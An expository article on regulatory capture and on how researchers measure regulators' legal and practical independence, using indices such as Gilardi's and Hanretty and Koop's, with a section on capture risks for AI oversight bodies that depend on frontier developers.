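# How Formal Independence and Staffing Shape Capture Risk in AI Regulators

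## What is regulatory capture, and how could independence or staffing affect it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interest of the industry it oversees and against the interest of the public. It can affect regulators such as commissions that set electricity prices, agencies that approve medicines and supervisors that inspect banks. Capture can produce rules that keep competitors out of a market, weak rules, or strict rules that nobody enforces. Scholars have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in the United States. The term now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where several governments have set up AI oversight bodies, which are public bodies, with or without legal powers, that test, supervise or regulate AI developers.

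Governments try to guard against capture partly through the regulator's design: how far the law shields it from politicians, who sits on its board, and where its officials work before and after their time there. A regulator can be independent of politicians but still be influenced by industry, or be independent of both and still do its job badly. Most studies measure only one of these three things, so it is hard to establish whether the design works.

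### From ageing commissions to hidden information

Much of the early thinking about capture grew out of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising almost in name only, and that with age it would grow more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted the letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) and generalized the idea into a life cycle, in which a commission starts with a reforming mission and public attention, loses both, and ends up protecting the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory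 Capture*, point out that the letter proves little, because it records what one interested observer expected the commission to do rather than what it did.

In 1971, the economist George Stigler described regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians with votes, money and campaign help, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In return, the industry gets a subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, a curb on rival products or a fixed price. Firms tend to win because each has a great deal at stake, while a single voter has little reason to keep track of a rule that costs a few dollars a year. Stigler therefore argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

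Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s and found stricter limits where railway freight hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains. But states with long hauls may also have been sparsely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, and legislatures that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. The United States also deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's paper, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that incumbents obtain regulation to keep rivals out.

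Stigler also made little distinction between legislators and the officials who work under them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated the two and treated information as what the firm and the agency trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) sets out their basic model. A firm's production cost is C = β − e, where β is higher for firms with costlier technology and e is the manager's effort to save money. The government observes C but neither β nor e. A cost of 100 could therefore come from a firm with β = 120 and 20 units of effort, or from one with β = 105 and only 5 units. If the government cannot tell them apart and pays both enough to cover 20 units of effort, the efficient firm's manager keeps the difference, Ψ(20) − Ψ(5), where Ψ(e) is the pay needed to compensate a manager for effort e. Economists call this gain an information rent.

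Their 1991 paper on capture puts an agency between the government and the firm. The agency sometimes learns β. If it reports what it knows, the government can cut the payment. If it keeps quiet, the firm keeps the rent and can share it with the officials. Capture in this sense is collusion to hide information, and the firm will pay up to the size of the rent for it. One remedy is to reward officials for evidence that hurts the firm, by more than the firm could offer them to hide it.

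### Favours, information and outlook

A firm and a regulator's staff can exchange favours without a bribe or even a conversation. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model a firm that repeatedly seeks permission to make new products. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a product earns the firm 10 and does 30 of damage if it is unsafe, with a one-in-five chance that it is. The expected damage is 6, which is less than the firm's gain, so the government should approve the product unless it has proof of danger. An expert at the agency who finds such proof can hide it but cannot fabricate it, so the expert's silence turns a refusal into an approval. If the firm later hires experts who reported nothing, the next expert can expect the same reward for silence. The firm would have to conceal a bribe, but it can hire openly and say that it wanted the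 person's skills. If the firm deals with the agency only once, or cares little about the future, experts have no reason to believe that the reward will come.

The law-journal article *"Regulatory Capture": Sources and Solutions* classifies bribes and promises of a later career as corruption, and reserves "capture" for influence that falls short of both corruption and outright control. Most of the economics literature uses the term more broadly, to include bribes and career promises. The broader definition suits a question about institutional design because rules on officials' careers exist largely to prevent such exchanges.

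Dependence on the industry's information can skew an agency's decisions even when every official is honest. In *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a field in which the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's attempts to regulate itself. Because the agency needs the industry's cooperation, its rules may favour the industry even when it is pursuing the public interest. Moss and Carpenter, discussing McCarty's argument in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, note that such rules may still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. Dependence becomes capture when firms exploit it in ways that harm the public. They can do this by withholding information or by supplying too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described interest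 groups that use an agency's duty to consider every submission to bury it in technical material.

Cultural capture occurs when officials come to share the industry's outlook through common background, contact or status, without any bargain. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, distinguishes three routes. Officials trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. The supporting experiments come from psychology and economics. In one, trainee Swiss army officers randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than trainees in other platoons. In another, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people who wore a "star" label, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random.

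Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by the team setting up a new US consumer protection bureau. An executive mistook an employee of the company's existing bank regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The experiments showed that such biases exist among students and soldiers, which does not prove that such a bias ever decided a banking rule. Kwak accepts this and expects that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs.

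### What would count as proof

In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the theory from Stigler to Laffont and Tirole, along with later work on revolving doors, lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. He called the empirical evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". Several years later, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly correct but becoming less so.

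One problem is that people infer capture from results. Carpenter and Moss instead ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding and notes that, as its proponents admit, probably no case meets it without controversy.

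A lenient decision is not enough to show that a regulator has been captured, as a case Kwak discusses illustrates. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the suit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That put Citibank under the more lenient law of South Dakota, where its card business was located, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. An agency that issues a rule in the middle of a lawsuit, to the benefit of a bank it supervises, certainly looks captured. Yet Kwak, a sharp critic of that era's financial deregulation, grants that the decision could plausibly be defended, because sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules could make credit cheaper. A later disaster would not prove capture either, because a reasonable gamble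 can turn out badly.

Suspicions of regulatory capture are sometimes unsupported by the evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars read this as a favour to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations would have had little need to, since every major group, including listeners and manufacturers, wanted the same outcome.

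An official's past work in the industry is even weaker evidence of capture. It may give the official an opportunity to favour the industry, and perhaps sympathy for it, but the official may also know exactly where a firm hides its problems. Carpenter and Moss compare such facts to neighbours overhearing a son quarrel with the victim days before a murder, which gives the police good reason to question the son but not enough to convict him.

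Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture destroys value C. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's scheme, capture is weak if B − K − C is above zero and strong if it is below. For example, if a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and capture destroys 15, the public is still 25 better off. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at most. If so, the sensible response is to reduce C, because abolishing the regulator would also eliminate the remaining net benefit.

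The three-part test is the right one for accusing a particular agency of capture, but it is arguably too narrow for designing an agency, because it excludes officials who come to share the industry's view without any firm having worked to bring that about, which harms the public just as much. A designer needs to know whether a given arrangement makes decisions that favor industry at the public's expense more or less likely across many cases. Studies of that question mostly rely on proxies, such as who moved to which firm or how often an agency imposed fines, and no proxy on its own fully meets any of the three requirements.

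### Two kinds of independence

Formal independence is the degree to which the law limits politicians' ability to influence a regulator's decisions before the regulator makes them. Independence in practice is the degree to which the regulator makes day-to-day decisions without interference, regardless of the law. Researchers usually measure both in ways that reveal little about firms.

A law that forbids ministers to instruct a regulator can make the regulator more or less independent of the company it regulates, depending on whose interests the minister was pressing. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether a private water company can raise its prices. If the company's chairman has been lobbying the regulator through the minister, the law closes that route and makes the regulator more independent of both the minister and the company. If the minister has instead been passing on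 customers' complaints and pressing for lower prices, the law stops that pressure. That leaves the regulator meeting with the company, whose engineers and accountants arrive every week with figures that nobody else can provide. The regulator becomes less independent of the company, even though its formal independence has risen as much as in the first case.

American examples suggest that distance from politicians could either protect a regulator from capture or expose it to capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators cited the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as a prime example of capture by oil companies. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that pro-industry pressure also came from voters and from elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. More distance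 from politicians might have helped. However, Moss and Carpenter credit independent commissions with reducing corruption in legislatures, but add that special interests then turned to the commissions themselves. Carpenter and Moss also connect independence with what they call corrosive capture, the weakening of rules or enforcement to suit firms. They write that when this happens inside an agency, it often reflects greater distance from the legislature, and that voters have never endorsed it.

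Insulating an agency from political influence removes a force that may push towards stricter or laxer enforcement, depending on who governs. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that changes of political leadership, together with public attention to mine safety, shaped enforcement at the US Mine Safety and Health Administration in ways that industry influence could not explain.

### The three levers

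Legal independence mainly limits politicians' influence over a regulator. It usually relies on fixed terms of office, for-cause removal protection (a rule that an official can be removed only for stated reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty) and a budget that ministers cannot cut in retaliation. Researchers combine such provisions into independence indices. The provisions are meant to stop politicians from trading the regulator's decisions for support, and to let the regulator make unpopular decisions. Making a regulator's budget independent of politicians can easily reduce its independence from industry, because a regulator funded by fees from firms depends on those firms instead of the legislature. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which drew fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, seemed to Kwak to be courting them as customers by promising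 lax regulation.

A board's composition determines what knowledge and assumptions its members bring to decisions. Members from the industry can make the regulator less dependent on what firms choose to tell it, but they also bring the industry's outlook. Academics, career officials and consumer representatives may counter that outlook, though perhaps with less command of the technical detail. Recusal, in which officials withdraw from matters involving firms they have ties to, is meant to keep their expertise while removing the most direct conflicts, but it does not address shared assumptions. Staff backgrounds matter for the same reasons. Kwak contrasts the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who care about the environment, with bank regulators before the financial crisis, which people rarely joined in order to protect consumers.

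Rules on careers address the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former officials from working or lobbying for regulated firms, should make a promised job worth less. Higher public pay should make industry jobs less tempting. Stigler made a similar point when he wrote that the way to get a different commission was to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". There is dispute over whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient. Firms may prefer to hire officials who have proved their skill by regulating rigorously, in which case a ban on such moves could drive away the people a regulator most wants.

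### Why AI makes the problem acute

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ many of the people who best understand those models, control much of the computing power needed to train and study them, and learn what a new model can do before anyone outside does. To check a developer's claim about an unreleased model, an oversight body needs access that the developer may have to grant and staff whom the developer would also like to hire. The developer's own engineers may also best understand what the test results mean. This closely resembles the complex industry in McCarty's model, except that experts' knowledge also dates quickly once they leave a leading company. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats some industry participation in AI policy as inevitable and also desirable, because it gives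 regulators technical expertise and visibility, although many of the policy experts interviewed were already uneasy about how much influence the companies had. An oversight body that shuts the companies out will struggle to judge what they are building, but one that relies on them for people, access and explanations is open to all three forms of capture at once.

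## How is a regulator's legal independence measured?

Researchers measure a regulator's formal independence by answering a fixed list of questions about the law that governs it, scoring each answer and combining the scores into an index. This lets them compare regulators that have little else in common. On one 0-to-1 index that later researchers have often adapted, Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44.

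### The Gilardi index

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi developed this index in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) to find out why governments hand regulation to bodies they do not control. One explanation was that doing so makes their policies more credible. Investors may stay away from a newly privatized telephone network if they expect ministers to change the rules after they have invested, and an independent regulator makes such a change harder. To test this explanation, Gilardi had to score each regulator's independence. He adapted an index that Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had published for central banks in 1992, and sent questionnaires to agency officials to collect the answers.

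The index has 21 questions in five groups.

| Group | Questions | What they cover | Weight of one question in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 6 | Length of term, who appoints, dismissal, other government posts, renewal, whether the law requires the head to be independent | 1/30 |
| Board members | 6 | The same six points | 1/30 |
| Government and parliament | 4 | Whether the law calls the agency independent, its duties to the government, its duties to parliament, who can overturn its decisions | 1/20 |
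| Finance and organisation | 4 | Source of the budget, control of the budget, internal organisation, staffing | 1/20 |
| Exclusive competence | 1 | Whether the agency regulates its field alone | 1/5 |

Each answer scores between 0 and 1. A term of more than eight years scores 1.00, six to eight years 0.80, five years 0.60, four years 0.40, a shorter fixed term 0.20, and no fixed term 0. A regulator scores 1.00 if nobody can dismiss its head, 0.67 if the head can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law does not mention dismissal, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will. Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five groups. He gave the groups equal weight because he considered any way of combining them "unavoidably arbitrary" and this was the simplest.

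The first version of the index covered 33 regulators in seven countries. The Belgian and Italian energy regulators scored highest, at 0.75. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) extended the index to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry regulated the sector itself. Telecommunications and electricity regulators scored about twice as high on average as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. This fits the credibility explanation, since a power station or a cable network is hard to move once an investor has paid for it.

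### A worked example

Imagine a country that creates an AI regulator by law. Its head serves a five-year term (0.60), cannot serve a second one (1.00), cannot hold another government post (1.00) and must by law be independent (1.00). A single minister chooses the head (0) and can dismiss the head at any time for any reason (0). These six answers average 0.60. Suppose that the board scores 0.50, relations with government and parliament 0.75, and finance and organisation 0.40, and that the regulator has its field to itself, which earns 1.00. The index is then

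(0.60 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.40 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.65.

That score equals the French telecommunications regulator's in Gilardi's first dataset and is well above the later average of 0.41. Yet the minister can dismiss the head the day after an unwelcome decision. A lawyer might well conclude that this power makes the five-year term almost worthless, but in an average the other provisions offset it.

The result also depends heavily on the weights, even when the law is the same. Without the single question on exclusive competence, the index is the average of the other four groups, 0.56, which was the score of the UK's Financial Services Authority. If all 21 questions count equally instead, the index is 0.58.

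Changes to the law affect the index just as unevenly. If the regulator had to share authority over its field with the government, its competence score would drop from 1.00 to 0.25 and the index from 0.65 to 0.50. Prohibiting dismissal of the head, which arguably matters far more for independence, would raise the index only from 0.65 to 0.68.

The choice of weights probably affects a single regulator's score more than it affects broad patterns. Gilardi repeated his 2002 analysis with different weights and got similar results. But nobody has found an obviously correct set. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti used the weights they found "most plausible". *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024) derives its weights from a survey of 87 respondents, so they still depend on judgement, but from more people.

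### Objections to adding up the law

In *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) identified five problems with Gilardi's index and similar ones, including weighting. They also objected that many indices confuse independence with power. An agency with many powers may still use them as a minister wishes, and one with few may be free from interference. Gilardi's question on exclusive competence is about power, and one index for telecommunications regulators gives extra points for authority to settle disputes between networks. If regulators with high scores on such an index achieve better results, nobody can tell whether their independence or their powers explain the difference.

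Laws are often silent on a point, and researchers have to decide how to interpret the silence. Gilardi gives the same score to a law that lets board members hold government posts and a law that does not mention the subject. But where politicians respect the regulator, the drafters may have thought a ban too obvious to write down. Researchers have also treated silence inconsistently. The central bank index of Cukierman and his co-authors scores silence on dismissal the same as a ban on it, while Gilardi's index gives silence only a third of the points it gives a ban.

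The order of the answers can also be doubtful. Gilardi ranks appointment by parliament above appointment by the cabinet. But a cabinet with a parliamentary majority may control both, and where each party in parliament can fill some of the seats, the board may become more partisan than one the cabinet chose. Even where the order is clear, evenly spaced scores may not reflect equal differences in independence. A ban on reappointment scores 1.00, one permitted reappointment 0.50 and unlimited reappointment 0. The hope of a second term may well influence an official, but the hope of a third may add little, because by then many officials want to retire or move on.

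### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop proposed to estimate the weights and the size of the steps from the laws themselves. They borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the regulators take the place of the pupils, the legal provisions take the place of the questions, and formal independence takes the place of ability. The method is called a graded response model, and for one regulator and one question it is

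x* = α + βθ + ε.

- θ (theta) is the regulator's underlying formal independence. Nobody can observe it directly, so the model estimates it from all the answers together.
- x* is the regulator's tendency, also unobserved, towards a more protective answer on this question.
- α (alpha) is the starting level for the question. It is high for protections that even reluctant governments tend to grant.
- β (beta) is the question's power to tell more independent regulators from less independent ones.
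- ε (epsilon) is a random error, which covers everything else that affects the answer.

The observed answer depends on where x* falls among a series of thresholds. For a question about terms of office, the answer changes from four years to five when x* passes one threshold, and from five to six when it passes the next. The model also estimates the thresholds, so the two steps can differ in size.

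The size of β determines how well a legal protection distinguishes more independent regulators from less independent ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a law contains a certain protection exactly when x* is above zero, that α is zero, and that ε follows a standard normal distribution. If β is 2, a regulator with θ = 1 has the protection with a probability of about 98%, and a regulator with θ = 0 has it with a probability of 50%, so knowing whether the protection is present helps a great deal in telling the two apart. If β is 0.1, the probabilities are 54% and 50%, and knowing whether it is present is almost useless. A negative β means that the supposed protection is more common among regulators that are otherwise less independent.

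Hanretty and Koop compiled a list of 502 regulators worldwide from the membership lists of international bodies in seven fields, including competition, energy and medicines. They received usable data on 175. In their questionnaire, they asked officials what the law contained and avoided the word "independence" to make flattering answers less tempting. To check the answers, they read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities. Agreement between the statutes and the officials' answers was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Regulators in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for those in poorer countries.

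Four questions had a β close to zero or negative: who appoints the board members, who appoints the agency head, what reports the agency owes parliament, and whether it has exclusive competence. When the executive appointed a regulator's head or board, the regulator tended to be slightly more independent by the other measures, whereas Gilardi's scoring counts such appointments as a sign of less independence. Hanretty and Koop removed all four questions and re-estimated the model. In the constructed example, this would remove the question that raised the AI regulator's score from 0.56 to 0.65.

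Hanretty and Koop recommend the length of board members' terms to any researcher who has time to look up only one fact about a regulator, because it separates regulators well over a wide range of independence. Terms of more than six years for agency heads, and full control by the agency over its internal organisation, were among the protections that governments granted least readily. They granted limits on reappointment more readily. Laws that did not mention the length of terms tended to give little independence overall, but a law that did not mention dismissal could be associated with more independence than one with explicit but weak rules on it.

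The model identifies provisions that tend to occur together, but it cannot establish which of them protect a regulator from pressure. If governments of every kind let ministers choose the board, the method of appointment will not distinguish regulators on paper, though it may matter a great deal once the board starts work. Hanretty and Koop acknowledge that appointment may be related to independence in practice. Leaving it out of an index of legal provisions is defensible, but a government designing a regulator should not conclude from this that it doesn't matter who makes the appointments.

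The choice of index can also change a study's conclusions. Gilardi (2005) studied why some countries insulate regulators more than others. A government that expects to lose office can make a regulator independent to stop its successor from changing policy. Gilardi found that formal independence rose with the risk of losing office up to a point and then fell, which made sense because parties that expect to return to power soon would mostly be constraining themselves. When Hanretty and Koop scored Gilardi's data with their model, the fall disappeared and independence simply rose with the risk. However, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, note that the two indices correlate quite strongly. They also concede that Gilardi's coding is "to some extent arbitrary" and welcome attempts to improve it.

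### More countries and longer periods

Jacint Jordana and co-authors have since assembled a larger dataset of about 800 agencies in 115 countries, more than four times as many agencies as Hanretty and Koop had. It extends well beyond Western Europe, where Gilardi's work began, allowing comparisons across very different legal and political systems. An earlier dataset by Jordana, David Levi-Faur and Xavier Fernández-i-Marín followed the spread of regulatory agencies in 48 countries and 16 sectors from the 1920s onwards, but it was designed to explain when countries adopted such agencies rather than how much independence each agency received.

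The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs its own survey. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* covers 149 regulators of energy, communications, rail, air transport and water in 42 countries. It scores independence, accountability and scope of action separately, which avoids confusing independence with power. But according to the OECD's *Governance indicators*, the independence score covers some aspects of independence in practice as well as in law. The average score in OECD countries hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, rising from 4.11 to 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 6, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*.

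Researchers still disagree about what to count when measuring independence. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) starts from the premise that there is no accepted method for measuring independence, either formal or in practice. Scores from different indices therefore cannot be compared, even when they are all labelled "independence".

Most of these scores also cover only one point in time. Susana Coroado's work on Portugal follows the same agencies through successive changes in the law, using twenty questions in five groups, adapted from Gilardi. *Rules or legacies?* (Coroado and Magalhães, 2022) reports that formal independence rose across the country's eleven regulators and that their scores, which had differed considerably in the agencies' early years, converged. Outside demands drove most of the reforms. Since 2013, board members at most of the agencies have served a single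 six-year term, which would score 0.80 for length and 1.00 for non-renewal in Gilardi's scheme. Coroado and Magalhães matched each appointment to the agency's score at the time, because using only today's scores would assign these protections to people whom ministers had appointed under weaker rules.

### Distance from politicians, not from industry

Gilardi's 21 questions include some about holding other posts in government, but none about whether a board member used to work for a regulated firm, owns shares in one or may join one after leaving. Hanretty and Koop state that they measure only independence from governments, parliaments, parties and individual politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti list indicators for both legal independence and independence in practice, but regulated firms appear only under independence in practice, where the indicators include the frequency of contacts with them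 and the revolving door. Legal scores are a poor substitute for this information, and *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies* (Policy & Politics, 2025) reports that formal scores often differ from scores for everyday practice.

Regulators score higher on the index if they are funded by industry fees, even though such fees can make them dependent on the firms. In Gilardi's 2005 version, a regulator funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates scores 1.00 for the source of its budget, and one funded by the government scores 0. If the imaginary AI regulator switched from government money to fees from frontier developers, its finance score would rise from 0.40 to 0.65 and its index from 0.65 to 0.70. A law that barred its officials from joining those developers for two years after leaving would not change the index.

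Coroado and Magalhães tested whether regulators with more legal independence have fewer ties to industry. Of the 152 people who joined the boards of Portuguese regulators between 1991 and 2019, 34% had worked in the industry their agency regulated. Of the 118 who had left by the end of that period, 18% went on to work in that industry. Neither kind of move was significantly related to the agency's formal independence, after controlling for sector and other factors.

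With only eleven agencies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It estimated that fewer board members moved to industry jobs from more independent agencies, but the standard error was about four-fifths the size of the estimate, so the data are consistent with either a real reduction or none. Sector predicted industry jobs better than independence did. Board members at banking, insurance and securities agencies were more likely than others to have come from the industry, and the difference was even clearer for jobs they took there afterwards.

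## Does independence in law produce independence in practice?

Legal independence seems to make regulators modestly more independent of politicians in practice, but governments can work around it. In December 2006, Portugal's energy regulator proposed letting the charges for using the electricity network rise by up to 16%. The government capped the rise at 6% by decree, which many people believed broke European law. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. Ennser-Jedenastik recounts in *Credibility vs. Control* that the government dismissed him at once so that he could not appear before a parliamentary committee, and two weeks later appointed an economics professor who had served in earlier cabinets of the same party.

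*Shall the law set them free* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) describes another Portuguese case, in which the government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of the competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. In both cases politicians prevailed over a formally independent regulator, but the energy decision protected customers, while the competition decision probably benefited large companies.

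### Sixteen regulators in law and in practice

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) compared legal independence with independence in practice for 16 regulators of finance, telecommunications or competition in ten West European countries. He scored each regulator's independence from politicians separately from its independence from the firms it regulated.

His indicators of independence from politicians included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how often the two sides were in contact, whether politicians influenced the agency's budget and organisation, and whether appointments followed party lines. For independence from firms, they included the revolving door, how often the agency and firms were in contact, and the other professional activities of the chair and board members. He also considered whether the agency had an adequate budget and organisation,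 presumably because an agency without enough staff has to rely on what firms tell it.

Maggetti then used fuzzy-set analysis, which tests whether one condition is necessary or sufficient for another. Each regulator receives two scores between 0 and 1, one for how fully it belongs to the group of agencies independent in law and one for the group independent in practice. If legal independence were sufficient for independence in practice, no regulator would score lower in practice than in law; if it were necessary, none would score higher.

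Legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, whether from politicians or from firms. In Gilardi and Maggetti's examples, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent of politicians in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator were less independent in practice.

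The correlations were weak too. Maggetti's scores for independence in practice correlate at 0.23 with Gilardi's index of legal independence and at 0.34 with the index that Hanretty and Koop estimated from the data. Differences in the law would account for only about 5% or 12% of the variation in practice. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with 16 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, so the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

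Older agencies also tended to be more independent of politicians. Legal independence seemed to help when there were several veto players, meaning parties or institutions that must agree before a policy can change, because a divided government finds it harder to punish a regulator. The agencies most independent of firms were those active in European networks of regulators, where they could get expertise and information from colleagues abroad instead of from the companies they oversaw.

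Gilardi and Maggetti also suggest that an agency with little independence from politicians should have a great deal from firms, because it "cannot be a servant of two masters". That is plausible when politicians and firms want different things, but an agency can easily serve both when ministers want to shield a company, as they may have in the Mateus case.

### How long agency heads survive

Hanretty and Koop studied many more regulators but used a much simpler measure of independence in practice. They collected the dates on which 321 chief executives of 87 West European regulators took and left office, then calculated each regulator's turnover and political vulnerability. Turnover is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive served. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of chief executive.

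Suppose that a regulator's chief executives have served four years on average, and that two out of five changes of government brought a new one within six months. Its turnover is 1/4 = 0.25 and its vulnerability is 2/5 = 0.40. To put the two on the same scale, Hanretty and Koop subtract the average for all regulators and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely regulators differ:

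(0.25 − 0.19) / 0.12 = 0.5 and (0.40 − 0.09) / 0.14 = 2.2.

They average the two results and subtract that from 1, so that a higher score means more independence. The imaginary regulator scores 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, compared with 1 for the average regulator, so it looks heavily exposed to politics.

Regulators with more legal independence scored higher on this measure after Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law and the number of veto players. But an increase of one standard deviation in legal independence raised the score for independence in practice by only around 0.2, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law mattered most. A difference of one standard deviation in the rule of law is about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom. For Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent in practice as Germany's, Greece would have needed to become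 as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-highest legal independence in the sample.

The result depends a good deal on how Hanretty and Koop set up the analysis. When they counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant. Before they added controls, the correlation between legal and practical independence was only 0.03, even weaker than in Maggetti's data.

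A relationship that appears only after controls can still be real. A government with a poor record of respecting the law may write stronger protections to reassure investors, and then interfere anyway. Strong laws would then often coincide with heavy interference, even if each protection did some good. Gilardi's data show some sign of this. The typical regulator scored above 0.6 in Italy and below 0.3 in Germany, although Ireland, where the rule of law is strong, also scored above 0.6. Comparing countries with a similar rule of law is therefore sensible, but the finding's reliability depends on the choice of controls.

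Turnover is also an imperfect sign of independence. A chief executive may stay for many years because ministers respect the agency or because the official is obedient. Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 people in their data who had served for at least twelve years and found little sign of subservience. Most had led agencies where no chief executive had lost the job because of a change of government. But an official who deferred to each new government would look just as independent on this measure.

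The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Maggetti tested whether legal independence was necessary or sufficient, while Hanretty and Koop estimated its average effect after controlling for other factors. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it greatly raises the risk. Similarly, a longer term of office may help many regulators a little, even though some remain weak with it and others are strong without it. The studies also used different measures of independence in practice. Maggetti's indicators cover contacts, budgets and influence on decisions, while Hanretty and Koop used chief executives' careers, which mainly show whether politicians replace people they dislike.

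Only Maggetti measured independence from firms directly. Hanretty and Koop tested a related idea, that regulators might be freer of politicians in economies where dense networks link companies with one another and with government. The proposed reason was that those regulators rely on industry instead. Regulators' chief executives stayed in office longer in such economies, but there was no significant effect on the combined measure. The better evidence that legal independence works therefore concerns independence from politicians, and it leaves open whether the same laws protect a regulator from industry.

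### Appointing allies instead of giving orders

A minister who can give a regulator orders has little reason to care who runs it. If the law forbids such orders, the minister has more reason to appoint someone who wants the same things. Legal independence could therefore lead governments to control regulators through appointments instead of orders. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) tested this with about 700 top-level appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013.

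He searched annual reports, press archives and biographical databases for ties between appointees and political parties, such as having held office for a party, stood as its candidate, worked for one of its politicians or belonged to it. He then compared these ties with the parts of Gilardi's index that cover agency heads and board members.

Appointees to the most legally independent agencies were more likely to have ties to a governing party than appointees to the least independent ones. In the fifth of appointments with the least legal independence, 14% had such ties, compared with around 20% in the middle three-fifths and 35% in the top fifth. With controls for factors such as agency size and age, the estimated probability of such ties rose from 3% at the lowest level of legal independence in the data to between 26% and 28% at the highest. Ennser-Jedenastik told scilog, in *Between party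 politics and independence*, that governments "did not just accept the loss of control".

Another possible explanation is that countries where parties routinely hand out public jobs have the greatest need to reassure investors, and write stronger laws for that reason. Party ties did vary by country, from half of the Austrian appointees to none of the Danish or Finnish ones. But the pattern persisted when Ennser-Jedenastik controlled for differences between countries, which makes this explanation less likely. Parties may also want these posts as rewards, especially where they cannot fill ordinary civil service jobs. Ennser-Jedenastik warns that data of this kind can hardly prove cause and effect.

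Ennser-Jedenastik's earlier study, *Credibility vs. Control*, however, followed about 300 heads of 100 agencies between 2000 and 2013 and found no significant link between legal independence and party ties. The share of heads with ties to a governing party was 20% in agencies with low legal independence, 29% in the middle group and 23% in those with high independence. The later study also covered deputies and board members, who accounted for nearly two-thirds of the appointments in its main analysis. Governments may therefore place allies mostly on boards, where several seats come up at once and a single appointment attracts less attention.

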